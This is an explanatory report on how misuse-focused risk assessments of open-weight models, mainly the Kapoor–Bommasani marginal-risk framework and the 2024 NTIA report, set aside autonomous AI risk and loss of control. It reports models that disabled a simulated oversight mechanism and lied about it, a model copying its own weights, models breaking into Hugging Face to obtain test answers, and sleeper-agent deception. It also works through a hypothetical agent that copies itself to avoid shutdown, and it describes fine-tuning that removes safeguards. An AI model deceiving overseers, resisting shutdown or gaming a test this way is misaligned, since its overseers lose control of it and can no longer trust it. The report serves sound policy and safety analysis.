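# How misuse-centered assessments of open-weight models handle autonomous AI risk

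## Open weights, misuse and loss of control

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access only through a service it controls. Governments, academics and companies have published assessments of whether releasing the weights of powerful models is safe. Most concern people who would use a model to do harm, such as criminals who want help with hacking, and devote far less space to harm that a model might do by acting on its own.

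### What changes when the weights are public

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, and its weights are the numbers that determine which output it produces. During training, the model works through a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of that work without paying for it.

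"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source", although people often use the two interchangeably. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, an open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify it, while an open-weight release can leave the training data and the model's history opaque. Llama, for instance, has a restrictive licence and comes without its training code. Most safety questions depend on the weights, since they are what a person needs to run the model.

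Anyone can change a model once its weights are published. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on new data, which takes much less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. A small team can use it to adapt a model to a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. This is a form of tampering, which means changing a released model so that its safeguards fail or its capabilities grow. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are even easier to defeat, because they are separate from the model and the user can choose not to run them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can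 undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make the work laborious.

Closed models also have weaknesses. Users "jailbreak" them with prompts worded to get around the safeguards, and customers can abuse the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. But the company still holds the model, so it can watch for abuse and respond.

When a developer releases a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones. This suits a hospital or a bank that cannot send its data elsewhere, but it leaves the developer with no record of how they use the model and no account to suspend.

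Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it. Websites that host models can delist them, which stops casual users but not people who already have a copy. The French company Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. However, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on open weights that large or heavily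 used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have some effect.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

The simplest way a model can do harm is through misuse, when someone uses it to cause harm on purpose. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Developers also worry about misuse before release. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

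In an accident, nobody wants the harm, and the system fails at its job. One chatbot cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that a model made up.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model tends to pursue and what its developer or user intends, and it may occur even in a model that works very well. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the system made its way past the obstacles to the old location and ignored the coin. It had learned to reach the location rather than collect the coin, and nothing in training had distinguished the two goals. Feedback can also cause a mismatch. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for answers that human evaluators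 approved of. The models became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not become more accurate.

Accidents and misalignment are worth distinguishing because they respond differently to progress, although the line between them is not sharp and Bengio and colleagues class both as malfunctions. Invented facts and similar errors have generally become rarer as models have improved. With misalignment, early evidence suggests the opposite trend, because more capable systems are more likely to discover behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

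A case from July 2026 shows what this can look like outside a game. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to Fortune (2026), the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test they were taking, called ExploitGym. OpenAI said they had not acted with malicious intent. "Misuse" does not describe the event because no person had asked for a break-in, and "accident" fits poorly because the break-in took considerable skill and served the models' task.

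Hugging Face first tried to fight the intrusion with closed models from Anthropic, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work. Its team then switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai, which helped contain harm that no human had intended. Anyone assessing the risk of such harm has to count this as a benefit of open release.

Autonomous AI risk is the risk of harm from what an AI system does on its own, without any person intending that harm. It includes the Hugging Face break-in, as well as accidents that happen when a system acts with nobody checking. Some cases combine autonomous risk with misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of it. That person may then have no way to stop what follows.

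### Why agents matter more than chatbots

A chatbot produces text, which a person can reject before acting on it, though a careless reader may not. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps to reach a goal. It browses the web, runs code, creates files, sends messages, and sometimes hands work to other agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that failures of agents can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. One agent exposed a user's private image by passing it to an outside tool, a transfer no one had to approve.

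Misalignment also matters more in agents. A chatbot with an unintended goal can mislead its user, but an agent can take dozens of actions toward that goal before anyone checks.

Turning a model into an agent mostly requires software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. A company that offers a closed model as a service can limit which tools are available and watch how customers use them, but whoever downloads an open-weight model decides what to connect it to, such as a calendar or a company's servers. Open-weight models are good enough at agent work for this to be a practical concern. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, another open model from China, matched closed models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at such work.

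Agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, and errors can spread from one agent to another. If the shared model is open-weight, each operator has to find out about the fault and fix it separately. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence of such linked failures in deployed systems is still limited.

### Loss of control

In this report, "loss of control" means the severe case of autonomous AI risk, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Releasing a model's weights is not in itself loss of control. The developer gives up control of the copies, but whoever runs a copy can normally still switch it off.

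Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control would require three conditions together. AI systems would need certain abilities, including hiding their behaviour from monitoring, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down. They would also need a propensity to use those abilities against human intentions, either because they are misaligned or because someone directed them to. Finally, people would have to deploy them where they could do damage. An agent that can rent cloud computers and handle model weights has opportunities to do damage that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

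Some of the abilities have appeared in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not cause loss of control, mainly because agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. Agents have improved a good deal since then, and the break-in at Hugging Face came five months after that judgment.

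Experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Assessors therefore face a risk that is very uncertain in probability and could be extremely severe, with much less evidence than for fraud or cyberattacks.

### The choice of scope

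Every assessment has a scope, the set of risks its writers agree to consider before they look at evidence. The scope can determine much of the result, because nobody gathers evidence on a risk outside it, designs a test for that risk, or counts it when weighing the risks and benefits of release. The writers may then correctly find that release adds little risk of the kinds they examined, but a reader who remembers only "little risk" will come away with a broader conclusion than the assessment established.

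Several influential assessments focus on misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) presents a widely cited framework for understanding "risks of misuse" and applies it to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Technical research also leans toward misuse. When Casper and colleagues list the safety methods that open-weight models need, they describe tests of tampering as tests of "misuse threats".

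Some institutions have chosen a wider scope that includes loss of control. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always identify four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists other documents that use the term, including California's Senate Bill 53, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the safety policies of some leading AI companies. A study can still reasonably cover only misuse, since no team can examine everything, but that narrow scope needs a reason once people use the results to decide whether releasing weights is safe overall.

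Writers who say little or nothing about loss of control can give three reasons. One is that the risk is speculative, so there is no evidence yet on which to base an assessment. In 2024, the NTIA called the evasion of human control by AI systems an "as-yet speculative" risk.

Another reason is that open release does not add to the risk. A misaligned model might be just as dangerous on its developer's servers as on someone else's computer, in which case keeping the weights private would not reduce the danger. This argument relies on the concept of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other technologies already pose. Under the NTIA's version, a risk that arises equally from open and closed models does not count as marginal.

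The remaining reason for leaving out loss of control is that it belongs in another chapter or document. Bengio and colleagues cover it under malfunctions and cover open weights under risk management, some fifty pages later. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Giving this reason means accepting that the subject is serious. The division of labour is sound as long as someone examines how publishing the weights affects that risk.

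The three reasons are independent, so if one failed, the other two could still justify an assessment's scope. Each therefore needs a separate test, against the texts that rely on it and against what AI systems have since done.

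## The marginal-risk framework of 2024

In October 2023, an executive order told the US Commerce Department to report to the president on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The department responded with the NTIA report in July 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a research paper published on 27 February 2024, offered a method for working out how much risk an open release adds. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and the paper calls them "open" when their weights are widely available.

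Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led the work. Their project page lists 25 authors from 16 organisations. More than half held posts at universities or research institutes. Others worked for Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative, which build, host or promote open models. Some authors therefore had a professional stake in open release, but the argument is explicit enough for readers to check each step.

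Other groups took up the method. In May 2024, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, listed the method's six steps for a wider audience, and the NTIA used its own version of the marginal test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and closed models, and notes that most evaluations don't do this systematically.

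### Two definitions of marginal risk

To show why marginal risk should be measured, Kapoor and Bommasani give the example of language models that supply accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information is already on the public internet, so supplying it does not show that the models add to the threat.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) defines marginal risk in its introduction as the extent to which open models "increase societal risk by intentional misuse" compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. The restriction to intentional misuse was new. Two months earlier, in the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) had asked how far open models increase risk relative to the same two reference points,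 without specifying intentional misuse. The broader wording also remains in the February paper, whose discussion of risks opens with the question of what additional risk society faces because of open models.

The choice between these definitions determines whether marginal risk includes harm from autonomous AI. Suppose that publishing a model's weights made it more likely that an AI agent would damage other people's computers without anyone telling it to. Under the broad definition, that damage is part of the release's marginal risk, but the narrow one excludes it, however large, because it involves no misuse.

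*Position*, the version that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 as an example of an open model. Its abstract still focused on misuse.

Other summaries were less careful. In the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, a co-author said on the day of publication that there was too little evidence to characterise "the marginal risk of these models relative to other technologies". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* likewise introduces the six steps as a way to evaluate marginal risk in general. Neither sentence mentions misuse, so a reader could easily take the finding to cover every kind of risk.

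### The six steps

Kapoor and Bommasani adapted their framework from threat modelling, in which computer security engineers work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies the framework to one type of misuse at a time.

1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, such as spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients), and describes how someone would carry it out. This includes identifying "the potential malicious actors and their resources", since a lone hacker works differently from a government agency.
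2. **Existing risk.** The analyst establishes how much of this harm occurs without open models. Phishing, disinformation and cyberattacks all predate them.
3. **Existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** With the first three answers in hand, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make things worse. They add little if they repeat what is on Wikipedia, or if existing filters stop the harm anyway. They add more if they make a new kind of abuse possible or produce so much material that the police cannot keep up. The analyst can also compare open release with a closed release, or with a hypothetical baseline, but must then examine how well closed models' safeguards really work.
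5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Defenders will adapt, and open models may help them, for instance by improving the detection of disinformation.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as forecasts of how capable models will become or how cheaply people will be able to run them.

### Seven studies and two worked cases

To test earlier research against the framework, Kapoor and Bommasani picked one study for each of seven types of misuse: spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They judged whether each study covered each step of the framework clearly, partly or not at all, and found that six of the seven did not clearly cover every step.

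Gopal and colleagues (2023) described a clear biological threat, in which an untrained person obtains a pandemic pathogen, but did not compare the model's help with what is available on the internet. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not consider the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and Bommasani expect to be the larger expense. Seger and colleagues (2023) discussed malware without identifying who would use it.

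Only Thiel and colleagues' (2023) study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and explained why defences such as watermarks were easy to disable.

Kapoor and Bommasani stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it does not by itself show that open models add risk. Their sample is also small, and they chose it themselves. A study qualified if it discussed openness at all, even if it was not designed to compare open models with anything, so some studies received poor marks on a question they were not designed to answer.

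They then applied the framework to two cases of their own.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Digitally altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers use a model to find flaws. | Individuals or online groups make sexual images of acquaintances or public figures. |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, including fuzzers, which bombard a program with inputs until it fails. | Photoshop and face-swapping software predate open models. One Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women. |
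| Existing defences | Organisations layer their security and pay people who report flaws. | Platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns. |
| Evidence of marginal risk | The authors know of no successful malicious use of open models for this. Closed-model companies struggle to tell malicious searches from legitimate ones. | Users fine-tune open models to depict particular people, and non-experts can then use the results. Real cases have harmed people. |
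| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better. | Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Action against specially tailored models is. |
| Assumptions | Defenders invest in the tools and keep better access to them, and improving models do not upset the balance. | People will go on misusing models that are already public, and images can circulate on encrypted platforms. |
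| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

The paper's conclusion on intimate images counts in the method's favour, because it went against open release while the rest of the paper dwells on the benefits of openness. The conclusion on software flaws has held up less well. To illustrate what models could do, the paper reports that ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted a known flaw in a short piece of code. Open models had moved far beyond that by August 2026, when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. Anyone repeating the analysis now would have to re-examine the assumption that the balance between attack and defence stays roughly the same.

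### The footnote and the stated limits

Loss of control appears once in the risk analysis, in the third footnote, next to the list of misuse types. Kapoor and Bommasani note there that some people connect open models with existential risk through "speculative AI takeover scenarios, which we do not consider here". The footnote gives no argument and cites no one who has described such a scenario.

Takeover is also only the extreme end of autonomous AI risk. An agent could run up bills on rented computers and knock a hospital's website offline without taking over anything. The framework's narrow definition excludes these smaller harms without explanation.

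The paper acknowledges three other limits of the framework. It does not settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and does not count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It does not cover "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody yet understands. It can show where model developers and social media platforms need to work together, but it cannot make them do so.

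None of these describes the gap left by autonomous risk. AI takeover is not an unknown unknown, because the paper mentions it in a footnote. Adding a method for weighing benefits would not help either, because the benefits would still be weighed only against misuse.

### Why the authors kept to misuse

A narrow scope was easier to justify in early 2024 than it may seem in hindsight. Policymakers were then considering licences for powerful models and liability for their developers, and Bommasani and colleagues observed that concern about open models was "largely motivated by their potential for malicious use". Much of that concern rested on specific claims about bioweapons, phishing and disinformation. Checking those claims was useful and did not require a view on AI takeover. The framework also depends on evidence about particular harms, and there was little autonomous behaviour to study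 because the open models at the time, such as Llama 2, were poor agents.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2024 framework, have since given fuller reasons in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true level may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be sent back for repair. They expect financial controls and safety regulation to provide further protection.

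They also argue that the main defences against misalignment are the same as those against misuse, including better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. If so, a misuse assessment also covers much of the risk from autonomous AI. For example, a government that protects its power grid against hackers would also be protecting it against runaway agents, and would not need to predict which threat will come first.

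The argument about gradual trust works better for a cautious bank than for open-weight models in general, because anyone can download such a model and give it broad permissions the same afternoon, without first trying it on less important tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects separating out speculative risks and giving them low priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor support open releases because these promote competition and spread defensive tools, but they place such releases among the measures that "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI". They doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. Still, they accept that open release could make matters worse if such a system existed, which counts as a marginal risk on the broad definition.

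### The steps applied to an agent that copies itself

A hypothetical company downloads the weights of a capable open model, builds an agent around it and gives the agent an account with a cloud provider. The agent's job is to keep the company's websites running. It cannot do that job if it is switched off, so it copies the weights and its instructions to a second rented machine. When the company shuts down the first machine, the agent continues running on the second and makes more copies. Nobody at the company asked the agent to copy itself, and everyone there wants it to stop.

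Much of the threat identification is straightforward. An analyst can name the harm and describe how it unfolds, including the permissions that made it possible. But the analyst can't identify malicious actors or their resources, because there are none. The company is the victim and is careless at worst.

The analyst could look for a culprit in similar cases. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* predicts more experiments like ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator told it to destroy humanity, in which operators "recklessly and intentionally" give up control. Those operators would roughly fit the first step, but the company in the example would not, because it meant to stay in control.

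A better substitute is a profile of the AI system. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines loss of control as behaviour that emerges only when a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and evasion of monitoring occur together. Its scoring multiplies the three factors, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Motive and capability correspond fairly well to a human attacker's intent and resources, the information the first step requires.

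This makes the analyst's job harder. A bank's security team can assume that thieves want money, but a model's motives are uncertain, so someone has to test for them. The test results may not apply to every copy of the model, either. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, so the version on the company's servers may behave differently from the one the developer tested.

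The next step, assessing existing risk, is difficult because data are scarce. Officials can count the complaints that fraud victims file, but nobody counts agents that copy themselves. A low starting level would not be a problem in itself, as the study by Thiel and colleagues shows. But they could measure the low level in their study by searching forums, and any such count will leave out an agent that evades monitoring.

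Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine and plagued Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, are a partial comparison for autonomous AI agents. An agent needs far more computing power than a worm, but it can change its approach when something blocks it, while a worm follows fixed instructions. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a closer comparison. It involved models that OpenAI was testing, so similar harm can arise without an open release. But those models were looking for test answers, not copying themselves, and one incident does not establish how often to expect others.

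Some existing defences work by deterring people. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster but not an agent, though fear of a lawsuit may make the agent's operator more careful. Other defences work regardless of who or what is responsible. Kapoor and Bommasani note that email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A cloud provider can also close an account when the bills go unpaid, and a well-secured server keeps out agents as well as human intruders. But the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off an agent's access to it, as the developer of a closed model could.

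The search for evidence of marginal risk needs almost no change, because comparing open with closed release does not depend on anyone's intent. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights to copy itself completely. It could copy its surrounding software and keep sending requests to the developer's service, but only until the developer blocked the account. The company's agent already has the weights and could download them again if it lost them. Publishing the weights therefore removes an obstacle to self-copying, though how much risk that adds depends on the baseline.

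Kapoor and Bommasani reached a verdict of "low" for software flaws partly because they knew of no successful malicious use. An analyst who followed that example would look for self-copying agents in the wild, find no documented cases and also write "low", although "not shown" would be more accurate. Kapoor and Bommasani draw this distinction when they grade other people's studies, and it matters more for a harm that is new and hard to detect.

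The ease of future defence depends heavily on hardware. Stopping the spread of image generators is hopeless because many of them run on a phone. A model that can manage long tasks usually needs much larger machines, so cloud companies have a chance to notice unauthorised copies. However, Casper and colleagues report that even researchers find it hard to track where open-weight models go and how people use them. Cheaper computing would also reduce the cloud companies' chance of noticing copies. The final step should therefore include the analyst's forecasts of computing costs, as well as views on whether an agent could earn enough to cover its costs and whether its motives would survive further training.

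### Excluded by definition, not by method

Taken literally, the definition in the introduction excludes the self-copying agent, whatever the evidence about it. However, the six steps do not depend on that definition. Although they repeatedly use the word "misuse", only threat identification assumes a malicious person, and a profile of the system can replace the profile of that person. The other steps require information that is sometimes scarce, but they do not assume that anyone has malicious intent.

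The five properties that Kapoor and Bommasani treat as distinctive of open models also matter for autonomous AI risk, because they hold regardless of what anyone intends. Being unable to withdraw a model or monitor its use is at least as serious with a runaway agent as with a fraudster, because a fraudster can still be arrested.

The framework excludes autonomous AI risk because of how it was defined and applied. Other analysts can apply it differently, but their answers are unlikely to be as firm. An analyst can estimate the existing risk of phishing from years of experience, while both the existing and marginal risks of the self-copying agent are unknown.

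Under the framework, policymakers would consider further measures only if the marginal risk proves significant once research has reduced the uncertainty. Waiting for evidence does little harm with phishing, since new cases arrive daily. But the decisive evidence about agents that escape their operators might be the first serious incident, and by then the weights would be public.

However, the framework also lets researchers supply "arguments for why speculative threat models yield generalizable evidence" instead of a realistic threat model. A laboratory experiment in which an agent copies itself could therefore count as evidence if the experimenters explained why the agent would behave the same way on a real company's servers.

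## The 2024 NTIA report and the evasion of human control

Kapoor and Bommasani could set AI takeover aside in a footnote because they had chosen their own subject. The NTIA had less freedom because an executive order had assigned its report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The order gave three examples of what makes a model dangerous, including the evasion of human control. The agency copied that example into its glossary, explained in a footnote why it could not discuss the matter, and recommended against restricting open weights for the time being.

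### The third danger in the executive order

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, printed it two days later. The NTIA's assignment covered only open versions of "dual-use foundation models", a term that the order defines. A model of this kind learns from broad data, works in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters. It also does very well, or could easily do so after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

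1. making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
3. permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The clause about modification is important for open-weight models because a model that its developer had trained to accept supervision would still meet the definition if other people could easily make it evasive. Built-in safeguards do not exempt a model either.

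The wording could describe an AI system that hides its actions from the people running it, or a person who uses a model to hide something from a regulator. The order's sentence about safeguards fits the second reading better, because it mentions "users" who take advantage of unsafe capabilities. The NTIA nevertheless took the example to mean AI systems that escape human control, which is autonomous AI risk.

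Three days after Biden signed the order, Paul Scharre called all three dangers "somewhat speculative" in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023). He added that early forms of the abilities had appeared in leading models, so future systems could have them. On this view, the evasion of control was no more speculative than the other two dangers.

The order gave the three dangers as examples, introduced by "such as", and asked for a report on benefits, risks and implications in general, so it did not require a chapter on each danger. But since the order named the evasion of control, the NTIA could hardly treat it as outside the report's scope.

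### What the public comments covered

The NTIA invited public comments in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024, with a deadline of 27 March. It received 332 comments and held two public events, and it based much of its report on this input.

The NTIA's leadership favoured the marginal-risk approach early on. About a month after the invitation, its head, Alan Davidson, told a panel that the agency had "already learned" the importance of focusing on marginal risks and benefits, CDO Magazine reported in *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models*.

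Most commenters seem to have agreed, and the NTIA quotes some twenty submissions to show this. They came from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, civil society groups, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was among the more worried about biological weapons. Bommasani and colleagues also submitted a comment, repeating their 2023 brief's broad definition of marginal risk, which is not limited to misuse.

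The NTIA quotes dozens of comments in its notes on marginal risk, public safety, future uncertainty and policy options, but none of the quoted passages mentions loss of control. Each excerpt is only a few sentences long, so the full submissions may have said more. The closest passages are about catastrophic or unfamiliar risks in general.

Among the more cautious commenters, OpenAI wrote that it was inherently uncertain whether "catastrophic" risks would arise, and that scholars disagreed about their likelihood and timing. Microsoft warned that precautions would sometimes fail and that "unknown risks will emerge", although its examples were malicious prompts and the theft of a model by a foreign government. Anthony Barrett proposed that developers first offer a model through a service they control, and publish the weights only once they had enough confidence in their risk management, "including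 for safety risks and risks of misuse and abuse". Barrett at least treated safety as more than preventing misuse.

On the other side, the software company Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh their marginal risks, even for the most advanced models. GitHub, which hosts software code, said the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. EleutherAI, a developer of open models, argued that open weights let more researchers work on model safety. According to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the think tank R Street opposed arbitrary limits on the power of open-source AI systems. In the same summary, the Partnership on AI falls between the two camps because it wanted risk mitigations for all foundation models, open or closed, in proportion to the risk.

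These positions could be extended to loss of control. EleutherAI's argument extends easily because outside researchers could study deceptive behaviour in open models. Barrett's does too, because a trial period on the developer's own servers might reveal such behaviour while the developer could still withdraw the model.

### Footnote 7

The NTIA discusses loss of control mainly in a note to the third example in its glossary. The note begins by calling the evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk. The order names deception and obfuscation as means of evasion, and the note adds self-replication.

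The NTIA then argues that harm from loss of control would probably require AI systems more capable than any known in 2024, and that people would have to give them broader permissions and more resources than they usually did at the time.

The NTIA then writes that open models "introduce unique considerations" because people can remove superficial safeguards, experiment with the model, and deploy it with more permissions and in other settings than its developer intended. It thus concedes that publishing the weights affects one of its own two requirements for loss of control.

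In the rest of the note, the NTIA says that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently, which limited the harm they could do. As evidence, it cites an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which reported that agents had done well at the video game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real-life use. Researchers were still trying to get them to do well-defined jobs such as booking flights. The NTIA acknowledges that building capable agents was an active research goal, but concludes that it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth" because that work was at such an early stage.

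This was a fair description of agents in mid-2024, though the break-in at Hugging Face two years later puts the premise in doubt. The conclusion is less well supported. Agents' limited abilities were a good reason not to estimate the likelihood of loss of control, but the NTIA could still have discussed permissions. It could have raised questions such as who would notice if a small firm gave an open-weight agent access to its payment systems, or whether cloud companies should have to check. These questions don't depend on agents' current abilities, and they concern what the agency had just called unique about open models.

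Like Kapoor and Bommasani's footnote, the note treats the risk as a single extreme outcome. Its reasons do not apply to smaller autonomous harms that existing systems can already cause, such as an agent deleting a customer database. The NTIA gives no other reason for leaving out these harms.

### Human control in the chapters

The chapter on public safety covers "two discrete public safety risks": the use of AI by non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks through the automated discovery of flaws. These match the first two examples in the order almost word for word. The third is missing, and the chapter doesn't refer readers to the footnote that explains why. The NTIA does warn elsewhere that its list of risks is not comprehensive.

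The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, had told the NTIA that foundation models have at least two classes of potential harm. One is unintended harm, meaning effects that the people deploying a model do not want. A misaligned agent would belong in that class, but CISA's examples were security flaws and bias. The NTIA followed CISA, and in this chapter it discussed only a model that introduces security flaws into someone's software. It found this class of harm "more readily possible to prevent" than deliberate abuse, since the person deploying the model would rather not have the flaw.

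That is sensible for ordinary software flaws, which a willing owner can look for and repair. It is less reassuring for an agent that hides what it is doing, because a well-intentioned owner can help only after learning that something is wrong. The order's third example was about this kind of deception.

Human control comes up again in a passage on the benefits of openness. Open models help researchers with alignment, the work of making models pursue what people intend, and the NTIA cites studies that used Llama 2 to investigate training from human feedback. It weighs this benefit against the chance that some developers would ignore good safety practice and that malicious actors could misuse models, "increasing challenges to effective human control over highly capable AI systems". The threat to human control here starts with a malicious person, but one of the sentence's two sources is *Sleeper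 Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which language models trained to deceive stayed deceptive through later safety training. The agency therefore had some experimental evidence about deception when it wrote that it could not discuss the subject in depth.

The chapter on geopolitics also treats agents as tools that people use. The NTIA worries that rival countries could use open models to build "adaptive agent systems" and coordinated weapons.

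The report's scope was flexible in its chapter on harm to society. Sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented, come mostly from models too small to meet the order's definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for instance, has 860 million parameters, and the NTIA set its threshold at 10 billion. The agency covered these images anyway and said it was extrapolating from smaller models. This was reasonable, because the harm was real and growing. But the NTIA chose risks by whether harm had already occurred, so it went outside the definition to include these images while leaving out evasion of human control, which the definition names.

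In its summary of risks and benefits, the NTIA lists questions it considers too hard to settle, including whether open weights help safety research more than they "introduce new misuse or control risks". The questions on weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and sexual images all draw on several pages of discussion earlier in the report, but the only earlier discussion of control risks is a footnote and one sentence.

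A legal endnote goes further on this subject than any chapter. Some commenters had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects the publication of weights. The NTIA replies that restrictions would face fewer legal challenges if they rested on something other than expression. Its example is "a model's demonstrated capability to evade human control", the same danger the agency felt unable to analyse.

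### Three conditions for a marginal risk

The NTIA counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It differs in size between open and closed versions of dual-use foundation models.
2. It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models and for other technologies, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond what already-released open models have brought about.

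Nobody can recall published weights, so the NTIA uses the last condition to assess what the next release would add to those already in circulation. This condition matters most for policies that restrict weights, and less for measures such as better email filters.

The agency also warns against using its test to justify distributing an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. It writes that both open and closed models need risk management. The comparison is meant to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with similar risks and benefits.

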